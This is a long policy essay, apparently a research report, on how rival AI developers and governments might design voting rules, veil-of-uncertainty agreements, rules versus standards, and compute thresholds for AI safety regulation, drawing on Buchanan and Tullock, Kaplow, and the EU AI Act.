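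Forethought summarises four factors that Posner and Sykes use to explain the variety: decision costs, exploitation costs (which correspond to Buchanan and Tullock's external costs), how much members differ in what they gain or lose, and how much weight they give to the future. Posner and Sykes predict lower thresholds where members are alike and patient. This makes sense because members with similar interests have less to fear from a majority, and patient ones can wait for later votes to go their way. Developers fit this description only partly. They are in the same business, but a small developer that may run out of money next year has little reason to value votes it might win in five years.

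Forethought's note is rough and relies partly on its author's conversations with language models, so it is better evidence of which options exist than of how well they work. It reports that about 45 per cent of the intergovernmental organisations set up in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent used weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. A safety agreement among seven developers would fit both descriptions, but the pattern may only show what states were willing to sign.

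Weighted votes give more influence to members that contribute more, or that use a shared system more. Suppose the seven developers weight their votes by computing power and require 70 per cent to pass a rule, and each is equally likely to vote either way. A's vote then decides the outcome in 42 per cent of cases and F's in 8 per cent. With equal votes and a threshold of five, each developer's vote would decide the outcome in 23 per cent of cases. A has no veto under the weighted system, because the other six hold exactly 70 per cent of the votes, but it would have one if the requirement rose to 75 per cent. The United States has such a veto at the International Monetary Fund, where amendments need 85 per cent of the votes.

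The main argument for weighting votes is that it persuades powerful parties to join. Forethought reports that the United States wanted weighted votes in the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, and refused to join without them. Without A, an agreement among developers would lack the company with the most capable model. But weighted voting makes it easier for large parties to exploit small ones, and Forethought's summary of the research lists lower compliance as another weakness. Weighting votes by computing power would also give the most influence to the companies with the largest training runs and let developers buy votes by building more data centres.

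Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, combined weighted votes with a limit on delay. In its early years, if members could not agree unanimously on an important decision, the United States needed the support of others holding 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could reach without any European support. Our seven developers could require five votes for a new test at first and four after 60 days. A hold-out would then gain less by stalling, but a group of four that knew it would win after 60 days would have little reason to compromise.

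Organisations sometimes also protect weak members by letting them leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that clauses allowing members to leave are more common where decisions need only a majority or a weighted vote. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak states against later changes of policy. In a race between AI developers, this right would protect the public poorly, because a company that voted against a test and lost could leave and skip the test.

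Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, in which each member buys votes at a total price equal to the square of the number it wants. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. A member that cares a great deal can therefore outvote several that hardly care, but the price rises steeply. This takes account of how strongly members feel, which Rae left out. Posner and Sykes admit that the system may be too new or unusual to be adopted soon. Among developers it would also favour the rich, since 9 units of money mean much less to A than to G.

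### Losses outside the room

Under all these arrangements, only the developers' own gains and losses count. Suppose the figures in the table are totals for the group, and the cost of inaction falls entirely on the public. The developers will ignore that cost and choose a threshold of five, although four would be better for developers and the public combined. But no threshold protects outsiders from a decision that all seven developers like, which could include abolishing the test.

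Tarko counts harm to people outside the deciding group as part of the external cost, which falls as more of those affected have a say. One way to represent them is to give the decision to a regulatory agency. An agency can decide quickly because few people have to agree, but those few impose their decisions on everybody else. Drawing on the work of the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, Tarko argues that a legislature should create an agency only by a supermajority. Otherwise, a majority that may last a few years gives lasting power to an even smaller group. He has a point, but waiting for a supermajority also does harm, much of it to the public if companies go on releasing untested models in the meantime.

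Tarko also extends the model from clashing interests to mistakes. If more people can veto a policy, the group adopts fewer bad policies but also misses more good ones. Agencies tend to make the kind of mistake that gets them into less trouble. Tarko expects a medicines regulator to be too strict, because approving a harmful drug causes a scandal, while hardly anyone notices a useful drug that was kept off the market. He expects an environmental regulator to be too lax, because people blame the company for an oil spill but blame the regulator for lost business.

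An AI regulator might be too strict about faults that embarrass it when a customer complains, and too lax about attacks on strangers, for which the attacker or the developer would take most of the blame. Tarko reasons from incentives and a few cases, however, and does not measure how often agencies err in each direction. He would replace many national agencies with private certifiers or local regulators. That may work well for product reliability, but his own reasoning supports a wider authority for harm that spreads. He describes how California moved air pollution from local to state control because one county's industry polluted its neighbours. An AI model released in one country can likewise do damage in all the others.

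Another way to include the public is to require separate consent from several groups, so that none can shift burdens onto another without its agreement. A new rule might need the approval of five of the seven developers, the government and a panel representing the public. The council of the International Seabed Authority works this way. Forethought reports that the council's substantive decisions need two-thirds of all members and at least a tie in each of four chambers, including one for the main consumers of seabed minerals and one for the main investors in mining them.

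Requiring each group to consent separately means fewer proposals pass, though. If three groups each approve 80 per cent of proposals and judge independently, only about 51 per cent pass all three. Any one group can also block a proposal, so the hold-out problem returns with groups in place of companies. For example, the developers could refuse every new test until the government offered them a subsidy.

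A mixed board avoids some of this. The board of Gavi, which widens access to vaccines, includes donor countries, developing countries, the vaccine industry and civil society, and it votes by majority if consensus fails. Suppose the seven developers shared a board with four representatives of the public, and a rule needed eight of the eleven votes. Even if all seven developers agreed, they would need one representative's vote, but any of the four would do, so no single representative could demand concessions for it. The four representatives could pass a stricter test with the support of any four developers, even if A objected. Much would depend on who appointed the representatives, since developers that chose them would control the board.

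### Does unanimity protect the existing state of affairs?

Critics object that Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity standard favours whoever benefits from the status quo. If developer A profits from releasing untested models, requiring unanimity lets A continue, however much harm it does. Rae makes this point about an old council whose three chambers all had to agree, each by a two-thirds majority. He calls the arrangement "a fine hedge against doctrinal error", provided that the existing doctrine is altogether correct.

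The protection can also weaken the institution that provides it. Goldstein and Sykes say the WTO's reliance on consensus helped make it rigid, which frustrated both major American political parties for two decades and eroded US support for its rules. They also blame other features, including an activist appeals body, so the case does not show how much the voting rule mattered on its own.

Buchanan's reply, as Tarko presents it, starts from the claim that no objective standard lets an expert declare one state of society better than another. An economist can only propose a reform as a hypothesis, to be judged by whether the members of the group agree to it. Unanimity therefore requires reformers to find a version that the losers will accept, if necessary by compensating them, but it does not certify that existing arrangements are good. If the test gains the others more than it costs A, they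 can pay A enough to agree and still come out ahead. Buchanan and Tullock cite the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who thought that some public spending that could not win even a majority under ordinary taxes might pass almost unanimously if people shared the cost differently. They require unanimity only for the choice of procedure, as in the seven developers' founding agreement.

The reply works best among the developers, who are few and can bargain over a payment. It is weaker when the losers are members of the public, because millions of people can't easily organise to pay A to stop endangering them. A would also have reason to exaggerate its losses. The amount each side has to pay also depends on who starts with the right to do as they please, which is what the critics dispute.

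A rule-maker can deal with part of the objection by changing what happens when the parties disagree. In WTO disputes, a panel's final decision takes effect automatically unless the members agree by consensus to reject it, according to Forethought. Suppose an outside evaluator finds one of A's models unsafe. If the finding binds A only when all seven developers accept it, A can release the model by voting no. If the finding stands unless all seven reject it, any one developer can stop the release by refusing to reject it. A rival might refuse merely to hold A back, so the evaluator would have to be independent of all seven.

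## Can rivals agree on rules before they know who will lead?

The veil of uncertainty can give developer A a reason to consent only if A doubts that it will keep its lead, so we need to know how much doubt developers have and whether rule-makers can increase that doubt.

Suppose the seven developers consider a rule for whichever of them has the most capable model. That leader must let outside evaluators examine each new model for two months before release, and must share the safety findings. In illustrative units, the leader loses 12 a year under the rule and each of the other six gains 4, so the group gains 12. A developer that is certain to lead refuses the rule, but one with a one-in-seven chance of leading expects to gain about 1.7 a year and accepts it. More generally, the rule benefits any developer that expects to lead less than a quarter of the time.

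### Why lasting, general rules are easier to agree on

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Brennan and Buchanan give two reasons why people find it harder to identify their own interest in a rule than in a single decision. One is that a rule lasts. Suppose A is sure to lead for one more year, after which all seven developers are equally likely to lead. Under a leader's rule, A loses 12 in the first year and then gains about 1.7 a year on average, so it needs seven more years to break even. A would refuse the rule if it lasted three years and accept it if it lasted ten.

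The other reason is that a rule covers many cases. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a dairy farmer who opposes a cut in the support price of milk because it would almost certainly make him poorer. He might still support a rule against political interference in any price, since its overall effect on him is much harder to work out. Similarly, Developer B, which sells to drug companies, opposes a test that covers only biology, but it might accept a rule that evaluators test every model for whichever dangerous ability they currently consider most serious.

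A party that cannot predict its position will also try to avoid rules that could ruin it. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a community that draws one member by lot and lets that person decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, yet almost everyone would reject this, because the possible losses far outweigh the possible gains. For the same reason, the seven developers would probably reject a rule that let the current leader alone decide which models the others may release.

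All this assumes the parties expect the rule to last. If A thinks it can have the rule rewritten whenever it becomes inconvenient, a ten-year rule is worth no more to A's rivals than a one-year rule, so they have less reason to give up anything for it.

### How Rawls's veil differs

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stronger condition, the veil of ignorance. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they knew nothing about their own place in society. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes these people as unaware of their own and everyone else's status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education and psychological dispositions. People can only imagine being in this condition. Brennan and Buchanan rely instead on uncertainty that people already have, so nobody has to set aside what they know or act against their own interest.

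Their approach is more practical for companies, because A's directors know that they run A and answer to investors who know it too. But real uncertainty depends on the rule under discussion and may be slight. Brennan and Buchanan accept this and say the two veils become equivalent only when people know nothing about how a rule will affect them.

Even that limiting case would not protect the public if only developers were choosing. A developer that had no idea whether it would be first or seventh next year would still know that it would be a developer, so it would have no selfish reason to choose a rule acceptable to a hospital patient whose records an AI agent might leak. Behind Rawls's veil, the same chooser might turn out to be the patient. Brennan and Buchanan assume that everyone affected takes part in the agreement, but an agreement among seven companies leaves out the public.

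### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined what seemed to be a group of four people, but the other three were bots. Each of the four harvested trees from their own field and earned a bonus for every tree. The researchers assigned the fields at random, and some had many more trees than others.

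Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when adding to the harvest. The assistant could help the members with the poorest fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest fields. Participants behind the veil chose before they learned which field they had, while a comparison group already knew when they chose.

The table gives the effect of the veil as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. For example, if half the comparison group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of those behind the veil did.

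| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written task with charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

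The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, which are much lower than the first. The failure of study 5 suggests that the veil affects people's choices only when they see a principle described in words.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stand by their choices after learning their own position. They gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose in a hypothetical next round. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained by switching. Among these people, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the comparison group. The veil did not have this effect on people who had first chosen to maximise the total harvest.

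A company might well behave differently, because a board with a duty to its investors may reason more like someone who maximises expected earnings. Such a person would have chosen to collect the most trees, which was designed to give the highest expected harvest to a participant with an equal chance of each field. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness explained 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5 per cent. The veil seems to have worked mainly by making people think about fairness, whereas Brennan and Buchanan's argument assumes only self-interest.

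The participants also chose alone, for a bonus of about £1.50, without having to persuade six rivals. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), two of the researchers, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, call the work a proof of concept and say that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate procedures. The results are more useful for deciding how to consult the public. For example, a panel of citizens could choose between principles for oversight before its members learned which of them would bear the costs.

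### When two states would both pause

Uncertainty about who will win can also make restraint more attractive by reducing what a party gains from cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win.

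A safe victory is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so with an advantage of 1 it gets nothing. The cost of a catastrophe is in the same units, and a cost of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. A further variable determines how far luck, as opposed to capability and speed, decides the race. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

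| | Cost of catastrophe above which a state pauses if the other pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Full winner's advantage, little luck | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Full winner's advantage, more luck | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, little luck | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the two, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. More luck makes pausing easier to sustain because speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent when luck matters little, but only to 68 per cent when it matters more. A smaller winner's advantage also makes pausing easier to sustain because losing a safe race then does a state less harm.

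Roussel and colleagues interpret the luck variable as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Their formulas don't quite support this, because one of the two states always wins. Adding a chance that both fail would not change the thresholds if that chance didn't depend on what the states did and failure did them no harm. The model is therefore better evidence about uncertainty over who will win.

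The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose luck matters little, the winner takes everything, and the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. The front-runner then prefers a mutual pause however small the cost of a catastrophe, while the state that is behind agrees only if the cost is above 3.56. Because a pause preserves the existing order, the obstacle is the weaker party rather than the dominant one that concerned Buchanan and Tullock. Resistance therefore depends on the content of the rule, with A having more reason to resist the leader's rule and G a freeze on development.

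Nobody has measured these variables for real governments. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. That is plausible, but we don't know whether any government puts it above 1.59. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model assumes each state chooses only once and leaves out how either would check that the other had paused.

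### How often the lead changes

The strongest evidence that AI developers cannot predict their positions comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) puts the longest lead since GPT-4's at just over three months.

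Turnover this fast would change A's calculation. If its lead lasts seven weeks instead of a year, and all seven developers are equally likely to lead afterwards, A breaks even on the leader's rule after 56 weeks instead of eight years.

However, the count exaggerates how often companies change places, because it includes changes between models from the same company, such as when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook its GPT-5.3 Codex. Many leads are also too small to be certain. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, and each score has a margin of error of several points. OpenAI was at the top in 2023 and again in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

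Other differences last longer. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Computing power is even more unequal. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Differences in money reinforce this gap, because such a centre is very expensive to build. Governments also reinforce it by restricting chip sales. Epoch's analysis of trade data suggests that smugglers moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese companies could buy the chips freely.

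A large developer may therefore be unsure whether it will have the best model next spring, but it can be fairly sure that it will still be large. A, B and C could plausibly agree on a rule that burdens whoever is in the lead. They have much less reason to be impartial about a test with a high fixed cost, because all three know that F and G would suffer most. Buchanan and Tullock's argument holds only if nobody can predict permanent coalitions, and a division between large and small developers, or between American and Chinese ones, is easy to predict.

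Past changes in the lead may also be a poor guide to how developers will act. Even if the lead has changed often, a developer might treat the next race as the last because it believes the winner will stay ahead, for example by using its AI to speed up its own research so much that nobody can catch up.

### Making positions harder to predict

Rule-makers can try to reach agreement early, before the parties know who will benefit. But they also know less about the dangers then, so an early agreement is safer if it settles who decides and by what vote, and leaves the content of the tests open to revision. Developers founded later will have had no say in the agreement.

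Rivals can also agree on a rule now and start it later. Brennan and Buchanan argue that the longer the gap between approving a rule and starting it, the harder its effects are to predict. For the leader's rule, the gap needs to be longer than A's current lead. If A expects to lead for one more year and the rule starts after that, A avoids the initial loss of 12 and expects to gain from the day it starts. On Epoch's figures, a four-month gap would have outlasted every model's lead since GPT-4's. The gap would not help F and G if they expect to be just as small in four months. Until the rule started, the public would also be exposed to models that no outsider had examined.

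A delayed start also tempts developers to release models before the rule applies. Covering every model still on sale after the start date could prevent this, but it would burden choices that developers had already made. Brennan and Buchanan think people resist such burdens. In their example, everyone might agree to a future income tax because they can still decide how much to earn, but those who saved under the old rules would not agree to a tax on their existing wealth. A reasonable compromise would be to cover all models whose training begins after the agreement, even if the examinations start later.

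A third option is to make a rule depend on an event without naming a company. The seven might agree that two months of outside examination will become compulsory for everyone once any model breaks into a protected test network without help. The rule then starts when the danger appears, which may be sooner or later than a fixed date. Several developers must have a plausible chance of meeting the condition first. If the condition is a training run so large that only A can afford it, the rule effectively singles out A, and A will treat it as if it did so by name.

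Some effects of a rule will be predictable however it is worded. In that case, Brennan and Buchanan recommend a package deal that compensates the losers. Suppose each developer's chance of leading equals its share of the group's computing power. A, with 30 per cent, expects to lose 0.8 a year from the leader's rule, while the other six together expect to gain 12.8. The six could easily pay A to agree, perhaps by sharing the cost of the evaluators.

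F and G might still refuse to pay A for accepting safety checks. Brennan and Buchanan describe a land reform that everyone agrees would make a country richer. The reform can fail if those who would receive land refuse to pay for it, either because they think the existing estates are unjust or because they hope to win enough political power to take the land without paying. F and G may likewise feel that A doesn't deserve a payment. And if they expect the government to impose the rule next year anyway, they have little reason to pay for A's consent now.

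## How specific should the rules be?

Suppose the seven developers have settled who can change the test for new models and now have to write it. They could adopt a specific rule, which fixes in advance what a developer must do, such as having an outside evaluator run a list of 200 cyberattack tasks before release. They could also adopt a general standard, such as "take reasonable care that the model cannot help attackers", and leave evaluators to judge each release. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare this with traffic law, which can set a limit of 70 miles an hour or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. They call the two approaches rule-based and principle-based regulation. (A general standard in this sense differs from the technical standards that bodies such as BSI publish, which are often very specific.)

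### The cost of writing and the cost of using

In *Rules Versus Standards*, a much-cited work in the economics of law, Kaplow (1992) bases the choice between specific rules and general standards on when someone works out what the law requires. The rule-maker does this once, in advance, when writing a specific rule. Under a general standard, each developer has to do it before acting, and an inspector or judge has to do it again afterwards. Specific rules therefore usually cost more to write, while general standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them.

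Suppose a specific rule costs 10 units to write and 0.2 per use, while a general standard costs 2 to write and 1 per use. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 10 + 0.2*n* and the standard 2 + *n*. The break-even point is the extra cost of writing the rule divided by what it saves per use. Here that is 8 divided by 0.8, or ten uses.

| Uses before the requirement is obsolete | Total cost of the specific rule | Total cost of the general standard |
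|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12.8 | 16 |

If each of the seven developers releases two models a year, they use the requirement 14 times a year, and a rule is cheaper than a standard. But if new attack methods make the rule obsolete after six months, they use it only seven times, and the standard is cheaper. A speed limit is worth writing because millions of drivers use it every day and cars change slowly.

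An obsolete rule may need only a partial rewrite. Suppose the developers update the rule after six months and the standard lasts all year. The rule then costs 12.8 plus the cost of the update, and it is still cheaper than the standard if the update costs less than 3.2. So a specific rule can work even in a fast-moving field if someone can revise it cheaply, for example by changing one number.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than a standard whose content becomes clear only after they have acted. Developer D, unsure what "reasonable care" means, might test too little or hold back a harmless model for months.

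Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of how detailed a rule should be. A specific rule can set one test for every model or different tests for chatbots, agents and models trained on biology. A single test will burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Separate tests make fewer of these mistakes but take more work to write and apply.

### Few companies and large stakes

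Rules for the most capable AI models apply to only a few companies, so they are rarely used, which favours a general standard. The models also differ a great deal, so an evaluator may learn little about one model from a test that suits another.

The table leaves out the harm from mistakes, which matters more as the stakes rise. Suppose the specific rule gives the wrong answer for one release in ten, an evaluator applying the standard is wrong for one in twenty, and each mistake costs 10. Including mistakes, each use costs an average of 1.2 under the rule and 1.5 under the standard, so the break-even point rises from ten uses to about 27. The standard is now cheaper for 14 uses. If each mistake costs 16 or more, the standard is cheaper for any number of uses.

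Companies know more about their models than governments do. This is a reason to let them choose their safety methods, but it also makes their claims hard to check. An evaluator who has to rely on a developer's account of its own model might be wrong one time in five. High stakes favour whichever approach makes fewer mistakes, and that could be a specific rule rather than an evaluator's judgment.

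### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues deal with this problem by combining general principles with close supervision. They propose that governments start with broad requirements, such as "reduce risks to an acceptable level", and let developers work out how to meet them. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough, before releasing it. Regulators could investigate developers and correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Outside evaluators would test the models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. Governments would meanwhile hire experts and turn more of the principles into specific rules as good practices emerged.

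Some requirements can start out more specific than others. Schuett and colleagues think a government can already list the information that developers must report about their models. They would keep requirements for preventing misuse abstract, because the techniques are changing. For instance, developers had long used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. A rule requiring the older technique would have discouraged companies from developing the newer one.

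The proposal depends on several assumptions that Schuett and colleagues state openly. One is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, just as a building inspector can often recognise a weak beam without being able to design the building, but it requires inspectors with enough knowledge and access. Another assumption is that developers' interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues concede that this could support either approach, since a company might interpret a principle in its own favour or meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

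US nuclear regulation took the opposite path, with in-house government experts starting with concrete rules and later moving towards principles. Schuett and colleagues say a government might prefer to start with rules if adequate safety measures already exist, if people outside the companies can develop such measures equally well, or if legal certainty is a main aim. They did not think these conditions held for AI in 2024.

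The European Union has since followed part of their plan. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes the EU's AI Act as based on objectives, so that it can stay relevant as the technology changes. The detail is in a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies may use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but they don't have to sign it. A developer can therefore follow fairly specific instructions or justify its own way of meeting the general duty.

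The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their global turnover or €15 million. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, with advice from a panel of 60 experts. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information does not mean a company has broken the law.

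So for a year, developers were interpreting general duties that nobody could enforce, the situation Schuett and colleagues wanted to avoid. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A government that expects to have few qualified inspectors has a stronger case for specific rules, even if they fit the models less well.

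### Computing power as a threshold

The best-known specific rule for AI is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A developer can estimate the total from the number of chips, their actual speed and the length of the training run. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in total.

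The EU uses two thresholds, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. Above 10²³ operations, a model that can do many kinds of task counts as general-purpose, and its developer must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce risks, search for dangerous abilities, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

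*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives California's threshold and collects figures for several models. DeepSeek and Meta reported their own figures, and Epoch AI estimated those for OpenAI's two models.

| Model or legal threshold | Training operations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **EU presumption of systemic risk** | **10²⁵** |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
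| Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| **California's law SB 53** | **10²⁶** |

A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶ as a threshold for reporting, but the government has since revoked it.

In Kaplow's terms, such a threshold costs little to apply. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites earlier research for its advantages. The quantity is related to a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. A developer planning a training run can therefore tell in advance whether the extra duties will apply. Small developers can usually tell at once that they will not.

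A threshold can also make a general standard cheaper to apply. Suppose 100 new models appear each year and 14 are above the threshold. At the illustrative prices used earlier, judging all 100 under a general standard costs 102, including writing the standard. Checking all 100 against the threshold and then judging only the 14 costs 46, including writing both the threshold and the standard. The saving is worthwhile only if the 86 models that nobody examines closely are mostly harmless.

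That is becoming harder to assume because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the power to pause AI development, accepts that this is a central difficulty with thresholds. If better methods halve the requirement every year (an illustrative rate), an ability that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years. That is below the EU threshold, so the law will no longer presume that a model with this ability is dangerous, even though the danger will be the same.

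The estimates in the table show that computing power tracks ability only loosely. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4 and is much more capable, but training it took only about three times as many operations. If the estimate is right and includes everything that California's law counts, GPT-5 falls below the law's threshold.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power after training, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order counts computing power used after training.

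### What to count

Even a count of training operations depends on choices about what to include. The most important choice concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Suppose developer E uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a teacher and 3 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model on its outputs. The smaller model is below the EU threshold unless E has to count the teacher's training too. Casper and colleagues give the real example of DeepSeek, which partly distilled its V3 model from its more powerful R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of the computing that went into R1.

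Casper and colleagues would count all the computing power a developer uses to produce the final system, including what goes into the teacher model and preparing the data. They would exclude freely available resources, though perhaps not those the developer released in the previous six months, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model to avoid counting it. They would also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, so that the threshold doesn't discourage safety work. They would add a separate threshold for money spent, because either measure alone can miss a large project. A developer that buys a lot of text written by people spends more money and uses less computing power than one that generates its text by machine.

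These proposals close real gaps, but they make the rule harder to apply. They put general standards inside a specific rule, so someone has to decide whether a developer's estimate is "reasonable" and whether a piece of work served only to reduce risk. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that auditors can check, which is sensible but takes much more work each time than a simple calculation. The industry's own guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, are simpler and leave out the teacher model.

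Verification is another weakness of the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to confirm that a developer has reported its computing power accurately or disclosed every relevant training run. The threshold is easy to apply partly because regulators mostly rely on the number the developer reports.

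### Updating the number

A threshold should at least be easy to revise. The Commission can change the EU figure by a delegated act, which does not require a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support revising it and letting developers contest the presumption. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi,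 2026).

The delay shows that a number can be legally easy to change but still hard to agree on. People also disagree about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models has to rise as developers use more computing power, while one meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as efficiency improves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which would serve the first purpose but defeat the second.

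The AI Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. The seven developers could write one that sets it at, say, a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would save them repeated negotiations, but it would cover only the most advanced models. To catch older dangerous capabilities that have become cheap to reproduce, they would also need a test of what models can do.

### Compliance costs and size

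Fixed costs take a larger share of the budget for F and G than for the other developers. If budgets are proportional to computing power, with 300 units for A and 50 for G, a safety case that costs every developer 3 units takes 1 per cent of A's budget and 6 per cent of G's.

The evidence on costs is mostly indirect. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that small firms, start-ups and industry groups found some duties under the AI Act too complex for the risk involved and some duplicated by other laws. In 2026 the EU responded with amendments intended to cut compliance costs, especially for start-ups, and extended some concessions to medium-sized firms. The French and German pressure for a higher threshold also suggests that governments expect the duties to burden smaller local developers. Complaints and lobbying show what companies fear, but they do not measure compliance costs or establish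 that compliance has helped the largest developers gain customers, and companies have reason to exaggerate.

Under a general standard, G has to pay lawyers and safety researchers to find out what an evaluator will accept, while A probably employs such people already. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers can cope with this uncertainty because the leading ones have millions of customers and are worth billions. That assumption is reasonable for A but less so for G. A specific rule spares G much of that research, but it may require methods that suit A, particularly if A helped to write it.

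The EU's code offers a possible compromise, since a small developer can follow the code and a large one can design its own methods. The French developer Mistral has signed it, as have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A threshold protects the smallest developers more directly by exempting them, but a company that grows past it faces a sudden jump in costs, and a small company can still build a dangerous model.

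### Rules that arrive late

AI models improve while rules are being drafted. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), puts the doubling time at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months.

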